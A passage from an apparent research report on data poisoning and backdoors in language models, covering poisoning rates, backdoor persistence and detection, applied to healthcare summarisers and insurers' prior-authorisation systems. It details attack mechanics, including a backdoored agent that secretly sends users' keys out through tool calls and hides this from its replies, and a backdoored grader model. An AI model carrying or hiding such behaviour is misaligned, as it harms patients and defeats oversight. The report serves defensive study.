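| Xia and colleagues | names an antidepressant | 500 dialogues | 82% to 92% |
| Hu and colleagues | runs a command (rare string) | 2,500 documents | 1.4%, best of 32 attempts |
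| Hu and colleagues | runs a command (rare string) | 500,000 documents | 10.5%, best of 32 attempts |

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on the stage of training. In tests by Wu and colleagues, poisoned fine-tuning examples worked on at least 82% of triggered inputs. When they poisoned 10% of the pairs used for preference training with DPO, the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one model and 7% on another, even though both models had learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs. They suggest that DPO teaches a model to rank one answer above another but does not necessarily make it write the preferred one.

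No single number of poisoned examples can be called safe, even for one model, one behaviour and one clean dataset. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept all of these fixed, along with the number of poisoned examples, and changed only which examples they used. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% across their three test settings. Most studies pick poisoned examples at random, so they can badly underestimate an attacker who chooses them carefully.

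### Number or share

The medical studies seem to disagree about how much poisoned data is needed. When Yang and colleagues trained in biases that needed no trigger, orders for CT scans and X-rays kept rising until malicious answers made up about 75% of the training data. Xia and colleagues used at most 500 poisoned dialogues for their antidepressant backdoor, less than 0.6% of the data by their count.

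Much of the gap between 75% and 0.6% comes from their different denominators. The 75% is a share of 1,000 training notes, or about 750 notes, while the 0.6% is a share of single replies rather than dialogues. The counts themselves, 750 notes and 500 dialogues, are not far apart.

The more important difference is probably that more honest answers dilute an untriggered bias like the one against the vaccine, following the formula $k/(k+m)$, whereas more honest dialogues without the trigger do not weaken the antidepressant backdoor. This is an inference that neither study tested.

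Several results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues increased their clean data a hundredfold, and that data consisted of harmless requests without the trigger. Xia and colleagues used 500 poisoned dialogues with two training sets of different sizes. The dialogues made up a larger share of the smaller set, yet the attack succeeded 82% to 85% of the time with that set, compared with 84% to 92% with the larger one.

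Graf and colleagues kept the poisoned share of the training text constant while varying the number of poisoned examples, and tested a bias that needs no trigger. They pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Pfizer over Moderna. The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so the amount of poison grew twentyfold from the smallest to the largest, but the bias stayed about equally strong. If only the number of poisoned examples mattered, the bias should have grown, unless it was already close to its maximum.

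General damage to a model also seems to follow the share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text without any specific target. They measured Δ, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and found that it roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

In a simple smooth model, the exponent *a* would be 2. The weights would shift in proportion to ε, and the damage would grow with the square of that shift because clean training had already minimized the error. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues attribute to rare but informative examples in the data. Such a law does not predict that a fixed number of poisoned documents would suffice at any scale.

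None of these experiments shows whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data. Yang and colleagues replaced honest answers with malicious ones, so the number and the share rose together. A direct test would keep the number of false examples without a trigger fixed and add true examples about the same subject.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

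Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples without the trigger can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone do not. Their main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German.

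The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users. After this, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and neither did adding general instructions in place of the number lists.

Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so either could account for the German-speaking trait. Training links the trait to the task because the task makes up much more of the text than one name, so a smaller adjustment to the model is enough. The trait therefore never shows in ordinary conversation, which involves no number lists. Adding clean lists without the name rules out the task as the cause, so training links the trait to the name instead.

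They express this in a simple statistical model:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

*L* is the strength of the trait when the trigger appears in ordinary conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. *q* measures how closely the clean data matches the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for data that matches in everything but the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

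With the researchers' illustrative constants (*a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise *L* above 0.06. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B likewise needed about 500 poisoned lists before the backdoor appeared. The formula does not explain why a smaller model learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

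The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user with the trigger name asked for a bird name and got an outdated one made it write like someone from the 19th century in 8% of its answers to that user. When the training data also included 20,000 examples in which other users got current bird names, the figure was 72%.

In both experiments, the poisoned examples only hinted at the trait. A poisoned summary that omits physiotherapy shows the unwanted behaviour directly, and a model can learn it from such examples alone. With subtler poison, a hospital might fine-tune a trial model on a supplier's batch alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with its own similar notes.

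### Larger models

Larger models generally learn more from each example, and this seems to include poisoned ones. An early study, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), found that with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that the largest model was the least susceptible in another test from the same study.

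Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were poisoned. Larger models picked up harmful answers and political bias significantly faster. The trend was similar for the insecure-code backdoor but could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions were less susceptible. Because every training set was the same size, the study cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share.

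In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models learn better from a few examples, which could have hidden some of the clean data's diluting effect. The runs with half and double the usual amount of text are evidence against much dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and only the two smaller models.

Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same text and the same poisoned examples. After all later training, the attack with the file-path trigger still succeeded 13% of the time on the smallest model, 52% on the middle one and 93% on the largest. Commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters, and nobody has published such an experiment at that scale.

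A bias that needs no trigger may behave differently. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their biased models on clean conversations, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias and the two largest kept less than 15%. Together, the two studies suggest that larger models retain triggered behaviour better but lose a general preference more easily. However, the largest models in the two studies had only 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, and the studies differ in many ways besides the trigger.

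### How long a backdoor lasts

Clean training after the poison usually weakens a backdoor, though often slowly. Once Pythia had learned to switch to German almost every time, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone. The backdoor's success rate fell gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last.

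Fine-tuning on clean examples had a greater effect. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. Few hospitals have that many examples, but poisoned examples placed at the beginning were also mostly ineffective in sets of 1,000 and 10,000.

Souly and colleagues also imitated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 to below 30%. These examples directly opposed the unwanted behaviour, and a hospital cannot choose such examples if it does not know what a backdoor does.

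Other backdoors have survived much more training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues reported that backdoors they had deliberately trained into models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 92.0% after fine-tuning on clean instructions, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

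When a hospital or vendor fine-tunes a tampered model for its own purposes, the backdoor may stay largely intact or weaken. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes backdoors that remained highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), preference training on 10,000 examples of mathematical reasoning weakened a backdoor, but it still worked more than half the time. The training also made the model worse at its intended task.

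*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments in which a model that already had a backdoor was trained to have a second one with a known trigger. This erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In the other cases the first backdoor survived wholly or partly, or its trigger set off the new behaviour. The 56% may not apply to fine-tuning on ordinary clinical notes, which doesn't involve training in a second backdoor.

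### Why the evidence on persistence conflicts

Much of the conflict probably depends on whether the later training directly affects the implanted behaviour. If no later example contains the trigger, the new loss doesn't directly penalise the backdoor, so it weakens only when training happens to change the weights it relies on.

This would explain why ordinary text eroded the German-switching backdoor slowly while a few examples of the opposite behaviour nearly removed it. It also fits a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, as summarised by Souly and colleagues. In that study, backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, but most of those that made a model comply with harmful requests did not. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests but contains no examples that deal with sudden gibberish. None of these studies tested this explanation by varying only the overlap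 between the backdoor and the later data.

If it is right, training on a hospital's own records might remove some backdoors by accident. This could happen with a backdoor triggered by a drug's name, because the records would contain correct examples if the hospital's doctors had prescribed the drug and somebody had summarised their notes accurately. It would not happen with a backdoor triggered by a meaningless code, which would not appear in the records.

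*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes backdoors designed to survive several rounds of clean fine-tuning, even when the attacker does not know what the later tasks will be. Training methods that stop a model from forgetting its earlier skills made these backdoors last longer. A hospital has good reason to use such methods, because it wants to preserve the model's existing medical knowledge.

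## How a poisoned output becomes a wrong decision

A backdoor can survive all later training, but it harms nobody until a person or program acts on what the model writes. The damage depends on what the hospital or insurer uses the model for and who checks its output.

### Where generative models already feed decisions

WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is a closely watched pilot in Medicare, the US federal insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have had to seek prior authorisation, meaning approval in advance, for 13 services that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, such as steroid injections into the spine. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to help assess the requests. Software can approve a request without a clinician, but according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, licensed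 clinicians decide every recommendation not to pay.

Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a 2024 survey in which 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. That figure covers all kinds of AI, including older scoring algorithms that calculate a number from fixed fields, such as age and diagnosis codes, and generate no text. It therefore doesn't show how many insurers use generative models in coverage decisions. Insurers have consistently said that they do not use AI to deny prior authorisation, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

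Within WISeR, the evidence that a generative model is in use is strongest in New Jersey, where Genzeon runs the pilot on its HIP One platform. The software splits coverage rules into checklist questions, answers each from the patient's record and cites the page. It can approve suitable requests automatically and sends the rest to clinical staff. Genzeon's *HIP Clinical* says that HIP One uses generative AI to summarise health records, and TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* also mentions generative AI. So a generative model probably prepares some of what New Jersey's reviewers read, although both pages describe the product in general, not its Medicare setup.

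Less is known about the systems used in the other states. Cohere Health, which has the Texas contract, sells health plans a review tool built on fine-tuned language models, but the Texas pilot may use something else. The digital-rights group EFF, which sued for the programme's records, says outsiders know little about any of the vendors' AI systems. Health Care Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* reports that the Arizona vendor, Zyter, works in a consortium of four companies that includes Palantir. The models and training data of companies not named on a contract may therefore matter too.

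Doctors' offices have begun to use language models for prior authorization paperwork. DIHI's *Using AI to Reduce the Burden of Prior Authorizations* describes a Duke University tool that uses a language model to assess from a patient's chart whether the patient qualifies for Ocrevus, a multiple sclerosis drug. If so, the tool lists the records to attach and drafts the cover letter. *Needle in a Haystack*, from the insurer Oscar, explains how a language model could answer a reviewer's questions about a medical record. Insurers may soon use one model to review requests that another model drafted.

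In hospitals, AI scribes turn conversations with patients into notes, and Abtahi and colleagues write that AI agents increasingly coordinate scheduling, triage and laboratory work.

### From output to action

Readers are most likely to notice an error in free text, provided they can open the source. Insurers often can't. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* explains that they lack direct access to medical records and rely on summaries, often prepared by non-clinical office staff. If a doctor's model leaves a course of physiotherapy out of its letter to the insurer, the insurer's reviewer has nothing to check the letter against.

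The doctor who signs the letter could catch the omission. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) assessed letters by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found the clinical content strong but the administrative parts weak. A doctor used to such letters might check the paperwork details and trust the medical account, which is the part a poisoned model would change.

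An extracted label, such as "six weeks of physiotherapy completed: yes", is easier for software to use but harder for people to question. Page citations like Genzeon's protect much better against invented facts than against omitted ones. A nurse can check a "yes" in seconds by reading the cited page. But when the answer is "no" because the software found nothing, there may be no page to cite, and the nurse would have to read the whole record to find the missed physiotherapy.

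A score gives the reviewer even less to check. Suppose a model rates from 0 to 100 how well a request meets the criteria, and software approves anything from 90 up and sends the rest to a nurse. A trigger that raises a score from 70 to 95 gets the request approved without a nurse seeing it, while one that lowers a score from 95 to 70 sends the request to a nurse, who may still approve it. An auditor can list the inputs to an older scoring algorithm and redo the calculation, but a language model's score can depend on any phrase in the note.

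A tool call is a command that the model sends to other software, for example to book an appointment or order a drug. It can take effect without anyone reading the model's output. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that works through tool calls, built into agents based on two small open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The agents did software tasks correctly, but once the system date reached a certain year, they also issued a command that sent the user's passwords or keys to an outside address.

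The second command appeared in at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of ordinary ones. In the main test, none of the agents' replies mentioned it, because Pallakonda and colleagues had made the poisoned training examples by inserting the extra command into ordinary conversations and leaving the replies unchanged. When they showed the original 4- or 8-billion-parameter model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of responses.

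In a clinical version, the agent might renew a prescription as the doctor asked, add an order for a second drug, and report only the renewal. Many ordering systems would hold the second order until a doctor signed it, and Pallakonda and colleagues did not test anything like this. But they point out that users who start by approving each command themselves tend to switch to automatic approval after a run of correct results, and then read only the agent's summary.

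The attack also required more poisoned data than the simplest backdoors. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, it never produced a backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, regardless of their share of the data. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models issued the bad command on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when clean examples were outnumbered.

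### Models that grade other models

A hospital that cannot afford to have people check every summary might use a second model as a grader. In an invented example, the summariser omits a completed course of physiotherapy from 5% of its summaries of ordinary notes, and the grader catches 80% of the omissions, so 1% of the summaries keep the error. When the notes contain the trigger, the summariser omits the course from 90% of summaries. A grader that the attacker has not tampered with would still catch 80% of those omissions, leaving the error in 18% of summaries. If the trigger also makes the grader approve the summary, the error stays in all 90%.

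The two models could share a trigger if the hospital fine-tuned both on data from the same dishonest supplier or downloaded both from the same publisher. Rando and Tramèr's experiment shows that a grader can be backdoored, because the reward model they poisoned was used only to score answers.

An uncompromised grader may not help much either. GPT-4 missed nearly all the malicious answers that Yang, Jin and colleagues gave it, though it would presumably have done better at the narrower task of checking a summary against its source note. A grader must also be given the right output. One that read only the SilentCall agents' replies would have found nothing wrong.

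### 1,200 wrong denials in 100,000 requests

Even a large effect on the targeted patients can barely change an insurer's overall figures. Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 coverage requests a year and approves 80% of them, all correctly. The trigger appears in 2% of requests, and the approval rate for those requests falls to 20%.

| Requests | Number | Approved, clean model | Approved, tampered model |
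|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 98,000 | 78,400 | 78,400 |
| With the trigger | 2,000 | 1,600 | 400 |
| All | 100,000 | 80,000 (80.0%) | 78,800 (78.8%) |

The overall approval rate drops by 1.2 percentage points, and 1,200 people wrongly lose their treatment.

A statistician with the full year's figures could tell that the drop was not due to chance, since random variation across 100,000 requests has a standard error of only about 0.13 points. In monthly figures of about 8,300 requests, the change from one month to the next would be just under two standard errors, which is easy to dismiss. Approval rates also change for ordinary reasons, such as a new coverage rule or a different mix of patients.

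Breaking down approval rates by whether a request contains the trigger would expose the attack immediately. If the trigger is a clinic's name, that clinic's approval rate falls from 80% to 20% on roughly 170 requests a month, and the clinic would probably complain before any analyst noticed. But standard reports don't break down approvals by meaningless codes or writing styles, so they wouldn't isolate an attack triggered by either.

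Now suppose the attacker wants approvals. The 2,000 requests with the trigger are for a treatment that is seldom justified, and a clean model approves 20% of them, again correctly. The tampered model approves 80%. The overall approval rate rises from 78.8% to 80%, and the insurer pays for 1,200 treatments that it should have refused. If clinicians review only denials, they see none of these cases and have 1,200 fewer requests to review. Appeals are also unlikely to expose the error, because few patients appeal an approval.

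WISeR comes close to this arrangement because it guarantees a clinician's decision only for denials. Jeremy Friese, chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma vendor, told KFF Health News that the company's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. According to EFF, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, was not ready for the launch and told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was complete. CMS scores vendors on the accuracy of their decisions, so it could still find some wrong approvals.

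Somebody has to sample approvals to find the 1,200 bad ones. They make up 1.5% of the 80,000 approvals, so a random sample of 100 has about a 78% chance of containing at least one. A reviewer who found one would probably see it as an isolated mistake.

### Records that train the next model

The wrong decisions stay in the insurer's files after it replaces the model. Suppose it fine-tunes a clean new model on the year's decisions from the first version of the example. Of the 2,000 requests with the trigger, 1,600 ended in denial. By the formula $k/(k+m)$, the new model fits this data best by denying 80% of such requests, as the tampered model did, even though no attacker is involved any more. If appeals had reversed 800 of the wrong denials and the insurer had trained on the corrected outcomes, the denial rate would be 40%, still twice the correct rate.

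Cohere Health trains its appeals software on real health plan decisions and benchmarks it against clinical reviewers, according to *AI-powered appeals so your review nurses can close more and dig less*. That benchmark would miss an error inherited from those decisions if the reviewers had made the same mistake, for example by accepting the old model's recommendation.

Abtahi and colleagues warn that an AI scribe may also retrain on clinical notes it wrote, so that a poisoned scribe keeps reinforcing its errors. Doctors' corrections to the notes would weaken this loop, but doctors may not make them.

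An error can also spread without any retraining. Once a summary that omits the physiotherapy is in the patient's chart, a tool like Duke's may read it the next time the patient needs approval for something, even if the tampered model has been replaced by then.

### What human reviewers catch

The final safeguard in most of these systems is a clinician who can overrule the software. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that critics of WISeR doubt this is enough, because they argue that clinicians with heavy workloads often defer to a computer's recommendation, a tendency called automation bias. EFF says reviewers need enough time to assess a request and the authority to override the AI.

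Backdoors are well suited to exploiting this habit. In the example, the backdoor causes 1,200 of the insurer's 21,200 denials, or about one in 18. A reviewer who agrees with the software 17 times in a row has little reason to read the eighteenth file more carefully. Even if reviewers caught half of the 1,200 wrong denials, 600 would remain.

Two complaints from the pilot suggest that errors get past reviewers. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, and that the denial cited numbness as the reason. A doctor in Arizona requested approval for a neck injection and received a denial about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that AI garbled the records, though Friese says he has heard of no such errors at Humata. If the doctors' accounts are right, the clinician's review that CMS requires did not stop these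 mistakes, whether a person or a program made them.

These are two anecdotes, both from people who lost, so we can't use them to estimate how often reviewers catch a wrong recommendation. Measuring that would require giving reviewers realistic files with known errors, under normal time pressure, and counting how many errors they find.

The official figures don't show whether the denials were correct either, because a high denial rate may mean bad decisions or bad requests. EFF found in the records that two of the vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, which handles Washington, denied more than it approved. CMS itself was unsure. In March it asked Virtix to explain "denial patterns that raise questions," according to Hanson in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. Researchers estimated that use of the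 targeted services fell by about 20% compared with other states, but could not say how much of the lost care was wasteful. If a change of that size is so hard to interpret, a backdoor that affects 1.2% of requests could easily go unnoticed.

Appeals are another check on denials, and in some respects a better one, because the doctor can point to the page the reviewer missed. But appeals take time. A New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that one patient with back pain had already gone to hospital for more expensive care by the time the authorisation arrived.

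### Who might gain

A company that sells a drug could use a backdoor to make a model promote it, and readers would mistake the promotion for medical advice. In laboratory experiments, backdoors have made a counselling model name an antidepressant and an X-ray model recommend a made-up medicine.

A dishonest provider would benefit from making the reviewing model approve its requests automatically, and the sums can be large. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the services in WISeR, rose by nearly 700% in two years, and the health department's inspector general warned of possible fraud.

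Denials benefit whoever pays the claims or earns money by cutting them. WISeR vendors receive a share of the spending they avert, though they lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. EFF found that poor quality scores reduce vendors' payments by only 5% to 10%. This payment structure gives a vendor's employee a possible motive for tampering, and gives the vendor less reason to investigate a fault that raises denials than one that raises approvals.

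None of this is evidence that a vendor has tampered with a model. An executive who wanted more denials could more simply press reviewers to be stricter or change the software's instructions. Poisoning the training data makes the most sense for someone who lacks the authority to change the system openly, such as a data supplier or a junior employee, or who wants the result to look like an accident.

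Abtahi and colleagues name further possible motives, including sabotage of a rival hospital system and hostility towards a particular group of patients.

### Eight projected attacks

Abtahi and colleagues projected eight attacks on health care AI, none of which is a documented incident. They rated their confidence in a scenario as medium where studies in related fields supported it and low where they had to extrapolate with great uncertainty. They rated no scenario high, which would have required direct support from experiments relevant to health care.

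| Target | Projected harm | Estimated time to detection | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that advises clinicians | recommends certain drugs | 6 to 12 months | medium |
| AI scribe, through recruited patients | biases every model trained on the records | over a year, or never | low |
| Vendor's medical model | passes a backdoor to 50 to 200 institutions | over a year | medium |
| X-ray classifier | misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6 to 12 months | medium |
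| Operating-room scheduler | favours certain providers | 3 to 6 months | medium |
| Pathology classifier trained across hospitals | misclassifies rare cancers | over a year | medium |
| Organ allocation | favours certain centres or groups | 3 to 5 years | low |
| Triage in a crisis | gives certain groups lower priority | over a year | low |

Only the scenarios about the advising model and the scribe clearly involve generative models. The vendor's model could be generative or could only analyse images. The detection times are expert judgements because no actual attack is available to time.

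The advising-model scenario comes closest to a harmful prescription. In it, an insider adds 100 to 200 poisoned pieces of feedback to a set of 1,000 to 5,000, or 2% to 20% of the total. Rando and Tramèr had to poison about 5% of the annotations before the behaviour reached the finished chatbot, so the attack is plausible near 20% but doubtful near 2%.

The scribe scenario would take 200 to 500 recruits, 12 to 18 months and $20,000 to $200,000. Abtahi and colleagues expect the recruits' visits to bias later models despite making up less than 0.1% of the data, because they assume that 100 to 500 poisoned examples are enough whatever the size of the dataset. That assumption holds for some simple triggered behaviours, but genuine records of similar patients would dilute a subtle diagnostic bias. The scheme would also require hundreds of people to keep it secret.

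The precedent cited for the vendor scenario is the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders altered a company's software before it went out to thousands of organisations. A poisoned model could spread the same way, but the backdoor would also have to survive each hospital's fine-tuning.

The documented failures in WISeR have more mundane explanations. Hanson reports that Genzeon and Zyter blamed a rushed start in their replies to CMS. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* traces delays in Ohio to a portal that did not fully work for weeks, and late payments in Arizona to a billing mismatch. Nobody quoted in these accounts alleges data poisoning. Outsiders could hardly check for it because, as EFF notes, they know little about the vendors' training data.

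## Checking the training data and the model before use

The checks a defender can run depend on what they have access to. An insurer that fine-tunes its own summariser can inspect every training example. A hospital that downloads a model has only the weights and sometimes the clean public model they came from. A customer who buys access to a finished product can often only send it text and read the answers.

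### Screening the training data

The simplest text filters look for words that don't fit their context. ONION, for example, deletes each word in turn and measures how far the perplexity of the remaining text falls. If a sentence about physiotherapy becomes much easier to predict once a meaningless code is removed, the code is suspicious. A trigger that fits its sentence, such as a clinic's name or a common symptom, passes the filter. Clinical notes also contain many abbreviations and rare drug names, which the filter may flag because a general language model can give them as low a probability as a planted code.

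*SCOUT* describes a filter for triggers that look natural in medical text. It ignores whether a word is odd and measures how strongly the word pushes a model towards a suspicious answer. The defender trains a small trial model on part of the data, then takes the training examples that have the suspicious answer and deletes their words one at a time. The score of a word *w* is

$$S(w) = \frac{1}{|T_w|}\sum_{x\in T_w}\big(f(x) - f(x \setminus w)\big)$$

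where $T_w$ is the set of those examples that contain *w*, $f(x)$ is the trial model's score for the suspicious answer, and $x \setminus w$ is the example without the word. The filter removes every example in the set that contains one of the highest-scoring words. The defender then discards the trial model and trains the real one on what is left. This adds between 19% and 32% to the training time.

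In the insurer's training set, the suspicious answer would be a summary that omits the physiotherapy. The clinic's name would get a high score because deleting it from the 100 poisoned notes would make that omission much less likely, while deleting "lumbar" would change little.

The table gives the share of triggered inputs on which each attack worked, as a range across the models and datasets in the *SCOUT* tests.

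| Trigger | No filter | ONION | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare meaningless word | 91–100% | 5–30% | 3–24% |
| Biblical writing style | 96–99% | 29–77% | 42–67% |
| "Fever", to produce a diagnosis related to high blood pressure | 69–96% | 51–73% | 25–31% |
| Name of an invented app, to hide social media addiction | 95–100% | 67–76% | 25–44% |
| Words about vision, to recommend a provider | 31–100% | 0–86% | 0–52% |

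SCOUT clearly does better than ONION on the medical triggers, but much of each attack remains. It is weakest when the trigger is a writing style rather than particular words. All the models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and 5% to 10% of the training data was poisoned, which gives a filter many poisoned examples to find.

Some of the figures also look doubtful. One model's accuracy on ordinary diagnoses supposedly rose from 79% to 94% after filtering. The vision attack's peak success rate is 46% in the text but 100% in the results table. There is also no figure for how often an untampered model would link fever to high blood pressure, so some of the remaining "successes" may be ordinary mistakes.

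A word can be influential for good reasons. In clean data, "headache" may be one of the strongest signs of a diagnosis related to high blood pressure. SCOUT flags a fixed percentage of words even in a clean dataset, so it may delete the examples that a medical model most needs. The defender must also know which answer to suspect, which is easy when a classifier has 22 possible diagnoses but hard when a model writes free text.

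Other methods look at a model's internal activity instead of the words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that most backdoor defences began with image classifiers. Two of these defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, need the poisoned training set. In activation clustering, the defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every example through it and records the activity in a late layer. X-rays labelled "no fracture" should then form one group. If some of them got that label because of a trigger rather than the bones, they may form a separate, smaller group. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which the examples with one label vary most and discards those furthest along it.

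A set of summaries has no such labels. The notes also vary in specialty, length and style, so 100 poisoned notes among 5,000 may not stand out. Poisoned examples can also be placed in the wrong group. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that in backdoored models a trigger makes the internal activity for a harmful request resemble that for a harmless one.

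For a summariser, checking each summary against its note may be more effective. A person or a second model could list the treatments that a note mentions and the summary leaves out, then count the omissions for every clinic, drug and insurance plan. The poisoned clinic would have 100 omissions in 100 notes. This works because the training data contains both the false summary and the note that shows it is false. It cannot work for subliminal learning, in which the training text contains nothing false.

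### Comparing the weights with a clean model's

A defender without the training data may still know which public model a suspect model was fine-tuned from. Subtracting the public model's weights from the suspect model's weights gives the exact changes made by fine-tuning. But legitimate fine-tuning changes weights too, so the defender still has to work out which part of the change is harmful.

The crudest way to check an adapter is to measure how large its weights are. Yang and colleagues, who trained models to advise against the Covid-19 vaccine, compared adapters for Llama 3.3 70B whose training answers were 0%, 50% or 100% malicious. The adapters' largest weights were larger when more of the answers were malicious. A LoRA adapter's correction to the model is the product of two matrices, A and B, and the difference was clearer in B.

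A hospital with a single downloaded adapter could not use this result, because it would not know how large the values should be. For comparison, it would need a clean adapter trained in the same way, since the learning rate and the length of training also affect the size of the weights. The malicious answers contradicted what the model would normally advise, so training presumably had to move the weights further. An honest dataset in an unusual format might also move them further. A result from an adapter trained on data in which half the answers were malicious is also weak evidence about one trained on data with 1% malicious answers.

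Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for particular words to which the changed weights have become unusually sensitive. The method never runs the suspect model. For every token *w* in the vocabulary, it takes the internal signal $x_w$ that the clean base model produces for that token, multiplies it by the weight change $\Delta W$, and measures the length of the result. It then compares this length with the average $\mu_w$ and standard deviation $s_w$ of the same measurement in clean fine-tuned models:

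$$z(w) = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,x_w \rVert - \mu_w}{s_w}$$

The method repeats this for several early layers and returns the token with the highest score.

The method needs the comparison with clean models. Without it, the vocabulary rankings for two unrelated clean models were similar (correlation 0.78), because they mostly reflected the shared base model. In one test, the full method found the trigger in all three models, while the version without the comparison found it in none. About five clean models are enough, and they can be fine-tuned on a different task, so a hospital could train its own.

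The backdoors in these experiments made a model agree with a user's wrong answer about capital cities whenever a two-word phrase appeared. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token that the method ranked highest, out of about 50,000, was part of the trigger. Khilar had fixed the scoring method before creating those triggers, which makes the result more convincing.

But none of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. Khilar notes that a different detector that reads only weights had an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion (0.5 is chance). The first detector also discards numbers and very short words, so it would miss a trigger made of digits. When used only to decide whether a model was poisoned, it initially raised false alarms on two of six clean models, which had a different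 learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms.

Petrowitsch and colleagues looked in Qwen3.5-4B for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. They calculated how fine-tuning had changed the parts of each layer that send signals to later layers, and extracted the strongest new directions. They then translated each direction into a ranked list of words by estimating how later layers would turn it into text.

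Researchers built five backdoors, trained one of them in two ways, and made a harder-to-detect version of each, for a total of 12 settings. In 11 of them, the first ten words listed by the best method included a telltale one. For a backdoor that made the model bring up whales, the list began with "whale", followed by word fragments and common words such as "the" and "for".

A simpler comparison of the two models' word probabilities on ordinary text also ranked "whale" first. The tampered model never mentioned whales when answering ordinary questions, but the word had become slightly more probable everywhere. A backdoor that promotes a drug might leave a similar trace, but a model fine-tuned on medical notes will have medical words near the top of its list anyway, so the drug's name may not stand out. A backdoor that drops physiotherapy from a summary adds no new word to detect.

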